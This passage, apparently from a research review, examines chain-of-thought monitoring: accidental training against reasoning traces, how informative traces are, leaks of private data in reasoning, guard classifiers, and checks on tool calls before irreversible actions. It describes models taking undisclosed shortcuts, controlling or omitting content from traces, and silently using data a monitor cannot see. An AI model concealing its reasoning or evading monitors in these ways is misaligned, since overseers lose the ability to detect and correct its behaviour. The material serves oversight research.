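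Anthropic has accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to the reward system during training more than once, as the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes in its critique, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. One technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, much smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6. Exposure doesn't prove that the reward system penalised anything in the reasoning traces, but it makes the traces harder to trust.

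Redwood estimates that a few hours of work would have been enough to notice the larger error. It suggests checking 100 random examples of what the reward system received. If 8% of episodes were affected, the chance of finding at least one in such a sample is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%.

The smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. For errors like that, Redwood proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a stored episode, scores the episode again, and checks whether the reward changes.

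These accidents may not be the main source of pressure on Claude's reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude's traces reveal less than those of OpenAI's models, largely because Claude doesn't sharply separate thinking from answering. Training that polishes its answers would then polish its reasoning too. Korbak and colleagues explain that the same weights produce both kinds of text, so a change meant for one can affect the other. If Greenblatt is right, a developer can follow the rule against penalising reasoning and still end up with traces that make the model seem better behaved than it is.

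### What users and outsiders lose

Hiding the reasoning also causes problems for customers. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, complained that developers pay for reasoning tokens they aren't allowed to see. A developer whose application gives a wrong answer can't check where the reasoning failed. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace has disadvantages and tried to partly make up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas in its answer. This doesn't help a user who suspects manipulation and wants to see the ideas the model left out.

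Visible traces have allowed outsiders to look for information that appears in a model's reasoning but is missing from its answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited DeepSeek-R1, which returns its full reasoning. The researchers gave each trace, word for word, to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated the result as the answer that the reasoning should have led to. They flagged every case where R1's actual answer had a different meaning. The method is imperfect because V3 may suppress information too. But it would hardly work at all with a summary in place of the trace, because the summary might already lack whatever the answer lacked.

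When reasoning traces are hidden, outsiders have to trust the company to report problems with them. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's accidents because Anthropic reported them, and Redwood praises it for that. A less open company could have penalised its models' reasoning for months, by accident or on purpose, while telling the public that its monitors had found nothing wrong.

Korbak and colleagues worry that publishing reasoning traces would create pressure to make them presentable. This is a serious argument against publishing every trace, but a weaker one against showing them to outside auditors. A few researchers who read raw traces under a confidentiality agreement wouldn't create much of that pressure, and they could check whether the company's summaries and monitors leave anything out.

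### How much unpoliced reasoning reveals

The case for leaving hidden reasoning unfiltered depends on traces being informative when developers leave them alone. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways in which monitoring can fail. The trace may lack the information needed to predict what the model will do, it may contain that information in a form that people and other models can't easily understand, or the information may be clear and the monitor still gets it wrong. The first failure is the hardest to deal with, because no monitor can find information that the trace doesn't contain.

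In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model's reasoning predicts a harmful answer. They gave potentially malicious requests to seven open models from three families. In 3 to 12% of cases, depending on the model and the test set, either the reasoning or the answer was harmful, but not both. The dangerous cases are those in which harmless-looking reasoning leads to a harmful answer.

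They then had three language models read only the traces and predict whether each answer would be harmful. They scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect monitor scores 100. The language models scored between 66 and 88 and did worst on the two Gemma models from Google (66 to 79), although the margins of error there were six to eight points.

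Chrabąszcz and colleagues got better results from probing the models' internal activity than from reading the text. Their best probe scored 97.4. On the larger Gemma model, the best probe scored 93.4 and the best text reader 79.1. Training may explain part of this gap, because the researchers trained the probes for the task but used general-purpose models to read the text. Still, the result suggests that models' internal activity often contains information about the coming answer that a reader of the trace misses.

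The probes worked better when they used the whole trace. A probe that read only the last token before the answer averaged 72.0, while one that kept the strongest signals from the entire trace averaged 92.5. Even the better probes caught only about 40% of the cases that matter most, where harmless-looking reasoning led to a harmful answer. At that setting, they also wrongly flagged 5% of harmless answers.

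These results are weaker evidence against the position than they first appear. A model can answer a simple harmful request with little reasoning, so it doesn't need to write down what it is about to do. Korbak and colleagues expect traces to be most revealing when a task requires long planning, as a sophisticated cyberattack probably would. The test by Chrabąszcz and colleagues suggests that traces don't reliably predict ordinary harmful answers, which a service can check directly anyway, but it doesn't measure how well traces reveal a complicated plan.

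However, *Monitorability Is Trainable* warns that the latest models can do more without a written reasoning trace, which casts doubt on the future of monitoring. A model may also be able to adjust its reasoning on request. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its trace than any other current model, as measured by a benchmark called CoTControl. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Such control removes one reason to assume that a model can't hide anything, though it doesn't mean that the model is doing so.

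Developers therefore need a way to notice when traces become less informative. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using an ordinary language model to grade traces on legibility, meaning whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. This grading takes little enough compute to repeat throughout training. But a model that took a shortcut without disclosing it and wrote out a plausible solution might score well on both, so a developer would also have to test whether monitors catch known misbehaviour.

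The most direct challenge to leaving reasoning alone comes from people who also want to preserve it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training a model to write informative traces made its behaviour easier to monitor in several settings, whether or not its traces had previously become less informative. In the shortcut example, a developer could add 0.2 to the reward whenever the trace reveals what the model did. A shortcut the trace reveals would then earn 1.2 and one it leaves out would earn 1.0, so training would favour revealing the shortcut, but it would still favour the shortcut over honest work. Researchers don't yet know how well such gains survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

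## The case for checking reasoning like any other output

The argument for leaving reasoning unfiltered is strongest if users never see the reasoning. Many researchers who study privacy and harmful content think developers can't count on that, because reasoning often reaches people who were never meant to read it. They want services to judge reasoning by the same standard as answers. By that standard, Priya's assistant leaked Daniel's back surgery as soon as it mentioned the surgery in its trace, whether or not anyone had read it.

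### How reasoning gets out

Harmful content in a reasoning trace reaches users most simply when the trace is shown to them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *ReasoningShield* that almost all providers of reasoning models showed users the traces. The largest providers have since switched to summaries, but whoever runs an open model still decides who sees its traces.

A model can also put reasoning in its answer, where hiding the trace doesn't conceal it. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, searched models' answers for phrases that usually open a trace, such as "Okay," and "I need to". On average, 5.55% of answers contained reasoning, and for one small model, s1, the figure was 26.4%. The search may have counted some ordinary answers that begin with "Okay", but one example is clear. DeepSeek-R1 was booking a restaurant table and had to decide whether to give the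 user's age. It used a placeholder for the age in its trace and correctly refused. Then it started reasoning again inside the answer, wrote that the user was 41, and refused a second time.

Outsiders can also extract hidden reasoning on purpose. When Green and colleagues tried this, in 24.7% of cases the reasoning revealed at least one private detail that they couldn't get by extracting the prompt.

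*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) counts reasoning as output because interfaces may display it, logs may store it, and some APIs return it to the model on a later turn.

### Harmful content in traces

For *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 examples, each containing a request, a reasoning trace and an answer. A little over half of the 1,993 requests were harmful. Three large models labelled each part by majority vote, and people reviewed the cases where no model could quote evidence for its label. Under the final labels, 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers were unsafe.

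These rates are far higher than a normal service would see. The four models that wrote the text were Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B, and copies of both edited to stop them refusing requests. The nearly equal totals don't show how often a trace and its answer differ. In one case, a user asked how to get a banned item past airport security, and the model worked out ways to hide it before refusing to help.

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labelled 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces to see what harmful reasoning consists of. The traces came from four open models: OpenThinker-7B, two sizes of DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B. People labelled 691 sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the rest, using some of these as examples. It classed 68.9% of sentences as harmful, 8.5% as protective (for example, noting a risk) and 22.6% as neutral. The researchers had picked only traces already rated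 harmful or partly harmful, so these figures don't estimate how common harmful reasoning is.

Of the harmful sentences, 39% supplied harmful knowledge and 14% broke the task into steps. Only 0.5% showed the model recognising that it should refuse and then overriding that judgement. In about 70% of the traces that reached harmful instructions, the five sentences before the first instruction contained neither a warning nor an excuse for helping. A monitor that looks only for the model arguing against refusal would therefore find nothing to flag just before the first instruction in most of these traces.

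Whether some sentences are protective or harmful also depends on what follows. "This activity is illegal" is protective if the model then refuses, but harmful if it's a perfunctory disclaimer before the model helps. A check that reads the trace as it is written has trouble telling which applies, as a streaming detector does with an ambiguous opening.

### Private data in traces

Harmful traces mostly follow harmful requests, which a service can check before the model writes anything. Private data is harder to catch this way because a model may copy it into its reasoning during an ordinary task.

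Green and colleagues built 20 invented user profiles with 26 facts each, such as age and health conditions. Models acting as personal assistants had to decide whether to share a fact in a given situation. For example, sharing the user's age is appropriate for a doctor's appointment but not for a restaurant booking. The researchers instructed the models to write placeholders instead of real values in their reasoning. Six of the eight reasoning models used placeholders in fewer than 1% of traces, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, did so in about 5%. Between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one real value.

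The researchers then read 100 of the leaking traces and 100 leaking answers. Three quarters of the leaks in traces were recall, where the model was asked about a fact and wrote it down. Leaks in answers had more varied causes. The most common, at about 40%, was that the model misjudged what the situation called for. Teaching a model better judgment about what to share may therefore do little to reduce leaks in its traces.

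When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers with a leak fell by about 10 percentage points, but the share of traces containing private data rose by about 12. The models seemed to keep reconsidering and to become more cautious, and two of them also withheld more facts they should have shared.

Otroshi Shahreza tested a case closer to Priya's, where the data belongs to someone else. The tests focused on Apertus, an open Swiss model, but also included five other model families. Each model played an assistant for an organisation such as a hospital, an employer or a tax office. Its prompt contained three invented personal records, one of them the user's own, and a rule against revealing the other two. Some requests for another person's details were direct and others were indirect.

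In 3 to 49% of complete replies, protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer:

| Model, with reasoning on | Leak in the answer | Hidden leak | Leak in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 7% | 87% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75% | 13% | 89% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Apertus 70B | 51% | 20% | 73% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% | 65% |
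| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% | 50% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0% | 49% | 50% |

The figures are rounded, so some rows don't add up exactly. A team that tested only the final answers of Olmo 3.1 32B Think would conclude that it almost never reveals protected records, although half of its replies contained one somewhere.

All these requests sought protected data or something derived from it, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. But some models repeated records even when nobody asked about them. When users asked about opening hours or the deadline for a form, Olmo 3 7B Think reproduced another person's record in 8% and 32% of replies. The other models did so in 0 to 7% of replies.

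### When answers get safer and exposure grows

Checking only a model's answers can make a change that exposes more private data look like a privacy improvement. Qwen3 8B leaked a protected record in 55% of its answers without reasoning and in 42% with reasoning. But with reasoning turned on, about another 23% of replies exposed a record only in the reasoning, so the share of replies that exposed a record anywhere rose from 55% to 65%.

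Whether this matters in practice depends on who can read the traces. If r is the share of hidden leaks that reach someone who shouldn't see them, the share of replies that actually expose a record to such a person is

42% + 23% × r.

If the service displays every trace, r is 1 and the result is 65%. If only one hidden leak in ten gets out, the result is about 44%. Turning reasoning on reduces real exposure below the original 55% as long as fewer than about 57% of hidden leaks reach the wrong reader. A provider that returns only encrypted traces is probably far below that threshold, while a hospital that runs an open model and shows its reasoning to patients is above it.

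The main disagreement with people who want to leave reasoning alone is over r. They can accept every number in the table and still argue that r should be close to zero. Otroshi Shahreza, like Green and colleagues, thinks developers shouldn't rely on r being that low. The risk from Olmo 3.1 32B Think depends almost entirely on r, because nearly all of its leaks are hidden.

Reasoning doesn't always make answers safer, either. For Apertus 8B, it raised the share of leaking answers from 69% to 79%. It also made some refusals revealing. When users asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused 75% of the time if the person had one and 25% of the time if they didn't. The model looked up the diagnosis in its reasoning before refusing, so a user could often guess from the refusal that the person had one. A filter that searches for names, numbers or diagnoses would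 not catch this.

### Reasoning carried into the next turn

A leak in hidden reasoning can also reappear later in a conversation. In Otroshi Shahreza's test, the model first withheld another person's record from its answer but wrote part of it in its reasoning. The software removed that record from the prompt, leaving only the user's own, but kept the earlier reasoning in the conversation history. The user then asked a follow-up question about what the model had found.

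Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 such conversations, or 14%. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 7% to 25%. The other six models did so in 4 of 420 conversations, so this was rare for most of them.

Even a rare case is awkward for the operator, who sensibly removed a record the conversation no longer needed, because the copy in the reasoning undid the removal. An operator can prevent this by also deleting past reasoning, but not while the model still needs it to finish a task.

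### Telling the model not to write it

Otroshi Shahreza tried the simplest remedy, adding a sentence that told the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning. It didn't significantly reduce hidden leaks for any model. The only statistically significant change was an increase from 13% to 17% for Olmo 3 7B Think, while Qwen3 8B went from 22% to 23%. The placeholder instruction used by Green and colleagues had failed in much the same way.

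A developer can also edit the trace before the model continues. Green and colleagues let each model finish reasoning, had a second model replace every private value in the trace with a placeholder, and then let the first model answer. On average, the share of answers without a leak rose by 3.13 percentage points, but the share of appropriate facts that the models disclosed fell by 8.13 points. That seems a poor trade, though the first figure leaves out the benefit of a cleaned trace. The method also works only if nobody sees the trace before the replacement, so the service can't stream the trace live.

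### Guards trained on traces

A service can instead run a guard, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, on the reasoning trace. Developers have trained most guards on requests and answers, which are shorter than traces. In tests by Li, Wang and colleagues, answers ran to about 500 tokens and traces to more than 3,000. A model may also consider a harmful idea halfway through a trace and reject it at the end.

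The first test used 800 answers and 800 reasoning traces, labelled by three experts, from four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok 3. For the three models with reported results, all six guards did worse on traces than on answers, by an average of about 16 F1 points. The largest drop was 35.2 points, for the first version of Meta's LlamaGuard, which scored 42.1 on Grok 3's answers and 6.9 on its traces.

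Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 18 guards, several of them newer:

| Text judged | Average F1 of 18 guards | F1 of the best guard on traces |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 75.75 | 88.27 |
| Answers | 70.53 | 86.11 |
| Traces | 66.31 | 84.26 |

The average gap between scores on answers and traces was only about four points, and for YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best guard on traces, it was about two. Most guards still scored lowest on traces of the three kinds of text, but scores depended far more on the guard than on the kind of text, with the worst guard scoring 24.34 on traces.

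YuFeng-XGuard-8B missed 13.65% of unsafe traces and flagged 15.77% of safe ones. At those rates, if 100 of 100,000 traces were unsafe, it would catch about 86 of them and flag about 15,750 safe traces. Even if ordinary traffic produced fewer false alarms, a flag alone would hardly justify blocking an answer. Hiding the flagged trace from the user does less harm when the flag is wrong, because the user loses some insight into the reasoning but still gets the answer.

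Hiding only the offending passage, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would be better still, but the guard would have to find that passage. Wu and colleagues compared the guards' explanations with the sentences that justified each label, and the best overlap on traces was under 15% on a scale like F1. Some guards may have lost points for paraphrasing the right sentence, but software needs the exact text to remove it.

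Training guard models on reasoning traces helps them detect harmful reasoning. Li, Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 7,000 traces from four open models, each labelled safe, potentially harmful (the trace hints at a method but leaves out the details needed to carry it out) or harmful. They trained a small model first on about 4,000 traces where three labelling models agreed, then on about 3,000 harder ones. The resulting guard, ReasoningShield, has 3 billion parameters and an F1 of 91.8 on traces from the same open models. It scored 81.4 on traces from commercial models that were not in its training data, so it still depends partly on the style of reasoning it was trained on.

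Much of ReasoningShield's advantage comes from its instructions, which tell the model to examine each step. On the commercial traces, GPT-4o scored 65.6 with LlamaGuard's instructions and 80.2 with ReasoningShield's. Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters, scored 82.5 with ReasoningShield's instructions, slightly more than ReasoningShield itself. The trained guard's clearest benefit is its small size. Its 1-billion-parameter version processes traces about ten times as fast as Qwen2.5 and needs 2.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 135.

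ReasoningShield also produces an explanation for each verdict. Reviewers found that it identified the right evidence in 89.2% of 120 risky traces and didn't flag any of 80 safe ones. That is accurate enough to help a person review a flagged trace, but generating the explanation may take too long for a streaming check.

Assigning finer labels remains difficult. Kakkar and colleagues tested probes that read a model's internal activity. The best kind of probe scored above 0.85 at separating harmful sentences from the rest, but 0.35 to 0.40 lower when it had to choose among 16 labels. A small language model trained on their data had the highest score on the 16-label task, 0.64. A service that only has to decide whether to display a trace needs only two labels, but a researcher who wants to know how the model came to help would need more.

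These guards screen for content such as violence, fraud and weapons. They could easily let through the sentence "Daniel is having back surgery", which is harmless unless the wrong person reads it. To catch it, a check would need information about whose data it is and who will see the trace.

### Training models to reason privately

Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, think that instructions fail because developers train models to follow them in answers but not in reasoning. To test this without private data, they had another model rewrite DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces for school maths problems so that they followed instructions about the reasoning itself. These included instructions to use bullet points, reason deductively or write in the voice of Albert Einstein. They then trained six open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate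 the rewritten traces.

The training made the models better at following instructions in their reasoning but worse at following them in their answers. So Puerto and colleagues trained two small sets of extra weights, one for reasoning and one for answering, and switched from the first to the second when the reasoning ended.

The models then took two privacy tests, with instructions not to reveal confidential details in their reasoning or their answers. Training raised their average score, the share of cases without a leak, by about 22 points on each test. Qwen3 14B gained the most, rising from 41.2 to 93.1 on the test with password-protected information. Its reasoning improved more than its answers, with the share of leak-free traces rising from 12% to 90%. The smallest model's score on the same test fell from 42.1 to 22.6.

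This result helps explain why the extra instruction had no effect in Otroshi Shahreza's tests. A model may follow instructions about its reasoning only after a developer has trained it to do so.

Accuracy fell sharply on difficult tasks. All six models lost between 14 and 19 percentage points on maths problems, with Qwen3 14B falling from 45% to 28%. Puerto and colleagues partly blame their small training set, but they also cite earlier work that found a conflict between reasoning well and following instructions. Performance fell less on tasks about confidential information, and Qwen3 14B even became better at giving the information to users who had the right password.

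The privacy scores may also overstate privacy. Puerto and colleagues counted a leak only when the exact secret appeared in the text, so a trace that mentioned "the operation on his spine" instead of "back surgery" would not count as a leak.

Other researchers have targeted privacy more directly. Puerto and colleagues report that Das and colleagues (2026) trained models on reasoning that avoids personal details, and that Batra and colleagues (2025) adjust a model's internal activity to suppress leaks. Lan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make models reason about which disclosures are appropriate, but the models still copied private data into that reasoning.

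### Whether privacy training teaches concealment

A penalty for mentioning shortcuts can teach a model to take them silently. Similarly, training a model to keep private data out of its reasoning might teach it to keep using the data without writing it down.

That would be less of a failure for privacy. When a model cheats on a test, the trace is only evidence of the harm, but writing "back surgery" in a trace that others can read is itself harmful. Daniel would be better off if the assistant learned to plan around his absence without naming the reason.

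Training a model to keep private data out of its reasoning would be a bigger problem where the model shouldn't use that data at all. Suppose an insurer's assistant must ignore diagnoses when it sets a price. A mention of a diagnosis in its reasoning would alert an auditor. After privacy training, the assistant could charge more because of the diagnosis and leave no sign of it in the reasoning.

One existing result suggests that models can use private data that doesn't appear in their reasoning traces. When Green and colleagues replaced private values in the traces of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 with placeholders, the models' answers leaked as much as before. A follow-up test showed that both models took the values from the prompt and ignored the placeholders. Nobody had trained them to conceal anything, but a clean trace still didn't prove that they weren't using the data.

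Unlike a penalty, the method used by Puerto and colleagues trains models to imitate examples. It doesn't reward them for getting a result by any means that goes unnoticed, and it doesn't involve a monitor that they could learn to evade. Puerto and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning partly because of evidence that it can make reasoning less useful for monitoring. These are good reasons to expect less concealment, but the researchers didn't test for it.

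Training that deliberately strengthens a model's control over its reasoning worries people who monitor traces, because a model that can leave names out of its trace on request may be able to leave out other things too.

A developer could measure the risk with two tests that researchers have already used for other purposes. The first gives the model tasks with tempting shortcuts before and after privacy training, and counts how many shortcuts it takes without mentioning them, as Google did. The second uses pairs of records that differ in one field, which Otroshi Shahreza used to tell real disclosure from guessing. If changing only the diagnosis changes the insurer's price, but the trace never mentions the diagnosis, the model is using it silently.

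Some people who want to check reasoning would also reward or penalise each step during training. Kakkar and colleagues suggest this because a trace with a milder overall label can contain a larger share of harmful sentences than one with a more severe label. They found this in two of seven comparisons, and in one of those the shares were 62.5% and 41.7%. Seven comparisons is a small sample, and the share of harmful sentences doesn't measure how dangerous a trace is. Scoring each step would also put direct pressure on the reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues warn about.

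Running a guard on a finished trace doesn't have this problem, because it changes what people see without changing the model. Someone who wants to preserve traces for monitoring can support it, as long as the developer doesn't later train the model on the guard's verdicts.

### Keeping the data out of the context

When Otroshi Shahreza left the records out of the prompt, none of the seven models tested this way leaked any of them in the reasoning or the answer. This is unsurprising, since a model can't copy a record it never receives, but no other remedy worked nearly as well. Leaving records out also requires no training and doesn't reduce accuracy in maths. Otroshi Shahreza concludes that operators shouldn't put other people's sensitive records in a model's context without further safeguards.

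Software outside the model should also decide who may see a record, because models are unreliable at it. In one test, the rule allowed a person's registered representative to see that person's data. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B gave the data to 28% of users who claimed to be representatives but weren't registered, compared with 73% with reasoning off. An ordinary permission check would have refused them all.

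Priya's assistant needed only the dates of Daniel's leave. If the tool had returned "4 to 22 May" without the reason, the surgery couldn't have appeared in the trace, the progress note or the calendar invitation, and this would have done more than checking each of the three separately.

Leaks are harder to catch when no single piece of data is sensitive. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that prepares an expense report for a user's manager. The assistant reads a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for lunch, a contact card that identifies the guest as a recruiter at a competitor, and a search about non-compete agreements. It combines them and tells the manager that the user may be looking for another job.

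Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 cases of this kind. With reasoning on, four models revealed the sensitive conclusion in an average of 81.4% of answers and 82.4% of traces. Because the answers were hardly safer than the traces, checking the reasoning would mostly add an earlier chance to catch the problem.

They also tested remedies with a score that combines how often the assistant completes the task and how often it keeps the conclusion private:

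score = 2 × completed × private / (completed + private).

Without reasoning, six models completed 98.0% of tasks but kept the conclusion private in only 11.4%, for a score of 20.4. Adding privacy instructions to the prompt raised the score by about 3.4 points. On a separate set of cases, instructions raised it by 5.0 points and training by 16.2.

The task needs something from every tool in the combination, so blocking any one would leave the report incomplete. Trimming what each tool returns might still work, since the report may need the guest's name but not his job. But someone would have to decide in advance which fields each task requires, which is easy for a leave calendar and much harder for an assistant that accepts any request.

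## Tool calls that run before the check is finished

Even an agent that sees no private data can do harm if its tools change things outside the conversation. A service can remove an answer from the screen, but it often can't recall a payment or a message that someone has received. It is therefore important that the check finishes before the tool runs.

### When a call becomes an action

A tool call is text, and the model writes it token by token, usually the tool's name first and then the arguments. Suppose an assistant is writing a call that transfers 1,500 euros to Ana. Partway through, the software can see that this will be a transfer and that Ana will receive it, but the amount may read 15 or 150, and both are valid numbers. Ordinary software therefore waits for the end of the call before it runs the tool. A call of 25 tokens takes half a second to write at 50 tokens a second, so the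 transfer can start half a second after the model begins the call. (Displaying text can also trigger a network request, for instance when an application loads an image that the text refers to.)

Many safety checks take longer than half a second. OpenAI calls safety checks guardrails in its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guardrail on the user's request runs by default in parallel with the model and its tool calls. OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools by the time the guardrail triggers. If the guardrail takes one second and the model starts the transfer call immediately, the money leaves after 0.5 seconds. When the guardrail stops the run at 1 second, the application receives an error, but the transfer to Ana isn't reversed.

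A developer can change one setting to make the SDK finish running the guardrail before it calls the model. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this blocking mode when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and the parallel mode when speed matters more. But Priya's request was harmless, so even a blocking guardrail on it would have let it through. A guardrail on the final output runs only after all the tools have run.

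A developer can attach a guardrail to a tool. The guardrail inspects every call before it runs and can skip it. These guardrails don't cover tools that OpenAI hosts, or the built-in tools that operate a computer, run shell commands and edit files, which include some of the most powerful ones. OpenAI suggests human approval for shell commands and other sensitive actions. The run then records the pending call instead of executing it, and the application can store the run until someone decides, even if that takes a long time.

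Microsoft's Foundry platform also lets developers check a tool call before it runs. If the check flags the call, Microsoft doesn't execute it, and the agent stops until the user writes again. The check works only with certain tools, including Bing search, SharePoint and Azure Functions. A developer can switch it on for an agent that uses other tools, but it has no effect on those tools.

Microsoft has also published the Agent Control Specification, an open standard with eight points at which software can check an agent, including one before each tool call. In its example, a check reads the recipient's address and stops an email agent from writing to anyone outside the company. The application can also give the check a record of what the agent has read, so a developer could allow posts to a team chat until the agent opens a confidential document. Unlike Azure's default text filter, the specification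 is designed to fail closed, so an error in the check blocks the call.

### The case for starting early

Agents spend much of their time waiting for tools. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 212 recorded coding sessions in *TomasuLLM* and found that tool calls took an average of 9,315 seconds (more than two and a half hours) per session. Running calls in parallel when the model issued several at once saved only 54 seconds.

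Speculative execution can save more time by running a predicted call before the model has confirmed it. Typically, a small, fast model guesses the next call and the software runs it while the main model is still writing. If the main model then writes the same call, that call has already finished or is already running. If not, the software discards the result and runs the call the main model wrote.

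Nichols, Jekel and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls*, calculate the average time per step. Let G be the time the main model needs to write a call, g the time the small model needs, T the time the tool takes, and α the share of correct guesses. Without speculation, a step takes G + T. With it, a step takes

α × max(G, g + T) + (1 − α) × (G + T).

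If G and T are both 2 seconds, g is 0.2 seconds and 60% of guesses are correct, the average time falls from 4 seconds to 2.92. If every guess were correct, it would fall to 2.2 seconds. This method can never double the speed, because it can only overlap writing with running the tool, and the longer of the two still takes its full time.

In *Speculative Interaction Agents*, Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026) built voice assistants that start calling tools while the user is still speaking. In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a small model draft several steps of a customer service task and run the look-ups as it drafted. A much larger model reviewed the draft before the system took any action that would change a record.

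| System and task | Usual time | Time with speculation | Tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooper and colleagues, search questions | 4.5 s | 3.6 s | 71.6% → 71.0% |
| Hooper and colleagues, personal assistant | 7.6 s | 4.4 s | 54.9% → 53.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, airline customers | 305 s | 126 s | 86.0% → 86.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, retail customers | 162 s | 88 s | 88.6% → 87.7% |

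The first two rows are for a commercial OpenAI voice model. With two small open models, Hooper and colleagues cut the time to 44–61% of the usual, and accuracy fell by 1.1 to 3.5 percentage points. Much of the saving in the last two rows comes from letting the small model write most of the steps.

Speculation can also backfire. When Wang and colleagues adapted an older system called Speculative Actions to the airline tasks, it took 666 seconds, more than twice as long as running without speculation, and completed only 72% of tasks. The system's original developers might have got better results.

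### The case for waiting

A wrong guess does little harm if the software can discard the result, but many actions have effects that remain, and undoing them may require preparation. *CoAgent* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes a database. The data can't be reconstructed afterwards, so the software has to save a copy before it runs the command. CoAgent therefore has developers write each tool in three parts, which save what an undo would need, perform the action, and reverse it. Payments and external emails can't be reversed, so developers mark these tools as unrecoverable. When several agents work together, CoAgent holds a call to such a tool until every agent ahead of it has committed its own work.

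*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

The time saved is also tiny compared with the harm a wrong action can do. Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, calculates the expected value of an early start as

P × value of the time saved − (1 − P) × cost of the wasted tokens,

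where P is the chance that the guess is right. Suppose an early start saves two seconds, worth 0.56 cents at the earlier rate of $10 an hour, and a wrong transfer costs $5 to sort out. Adding that $5 to the cost of a wrong guess, the early start pays only if P is above about 99.89%. In the example above, 60% of guesses were correct. Fareed doesn't try to price such mistakes at all, and excludes irreversible calls however good the odds look.

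Waiting for confirmation also adds little delay in many of these cases. An early start can save at most the tool's own running time, and sending a payment instruction is often quick. Slow calls tend to be of other kinds, such as compiling a program or running its tests. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analysed coding sessions and found that the 17% of calls that lasted a second or more took up 97% of all tool time.

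### Which calls may run early

Recent systems largely converge on one rule, and Fareed gives the clearest version. Software may run a call early if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The call only reads, like a search or a look-up.
- The software can repeat the call without further effect, so that the corrected call replaces the wrong one.
- The software can stage the effect, for example as a draft or a message in a queue, and drop it if the guess was wrong.

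Any other call has to wait.

Some developers are stricter. Nichols and colleagues run a tool speculatively only if it uses few resources and doesn't depend on or change stored state. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) also assumes read-only tools, and suggests dry runs, rollback or human confirmation for anything else.

The second condition is the weakest. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPECMEM*, point out that deleting a file twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but deleting the wrong file is still a loss. Fareed's wording avoids most of this problem because it requires the wrong call followed by its correction to end in the same state as the correct call alone. Saving seat 12A and then seat 14C under one booking number meets that requirement because only 14C remains, but deleting the wrong file and then the right one doesn't, since both files are gone.

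### SPECMEM's gate

SPECMEM drafts tool calls from the user's past calls and has the main model verify them, which is faster than having it write each call from scratch. This made writing calls up to 1.74 times as fast. Running a drafted call before the main model has verified it could save more time, and Song and colleagues use a gate to decide when to allow this.

Developers mark each tool as safe or unsafe to run speculatively. The gate lets drafted calls to safe tools run at once and holds all others until the main model confirms them. Song and colleagues measured what a gate prevents by giving each unsafe tool a severity score from 1 to 10 and adding up the scores of all the wrong irreversible calls.

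The simulated streams each had 400 calls, 45% of them to unsafe tools. Each draft copied the user's last call to the same tool, so it was wrong if the user now had a different target. If someone paid the landlord yesterday and wants to pay the plumber today, the draft pays the landlord again.

| Policy | Wrong irreversible calls | Severity total | Harmless early runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every accepted draft | 124 | 800 | 255 |
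| Run unsafe drafts only if they closely match the request | 40 | 255 | 244 |
| Hold all unsafe drafts | 0 | 0 | 214 |

The second policy relies on confidence, meaning how similar the past request is to the new one. It prevented two thirds of the mistakes, but the average severity of mistakes was about 6.4 under both policies. In separate tests on real drafts, some wrong drafts had similarities as high as 0.9995, and a threshold of 0.9 still let through 33 to 60% of the wrong drafts.

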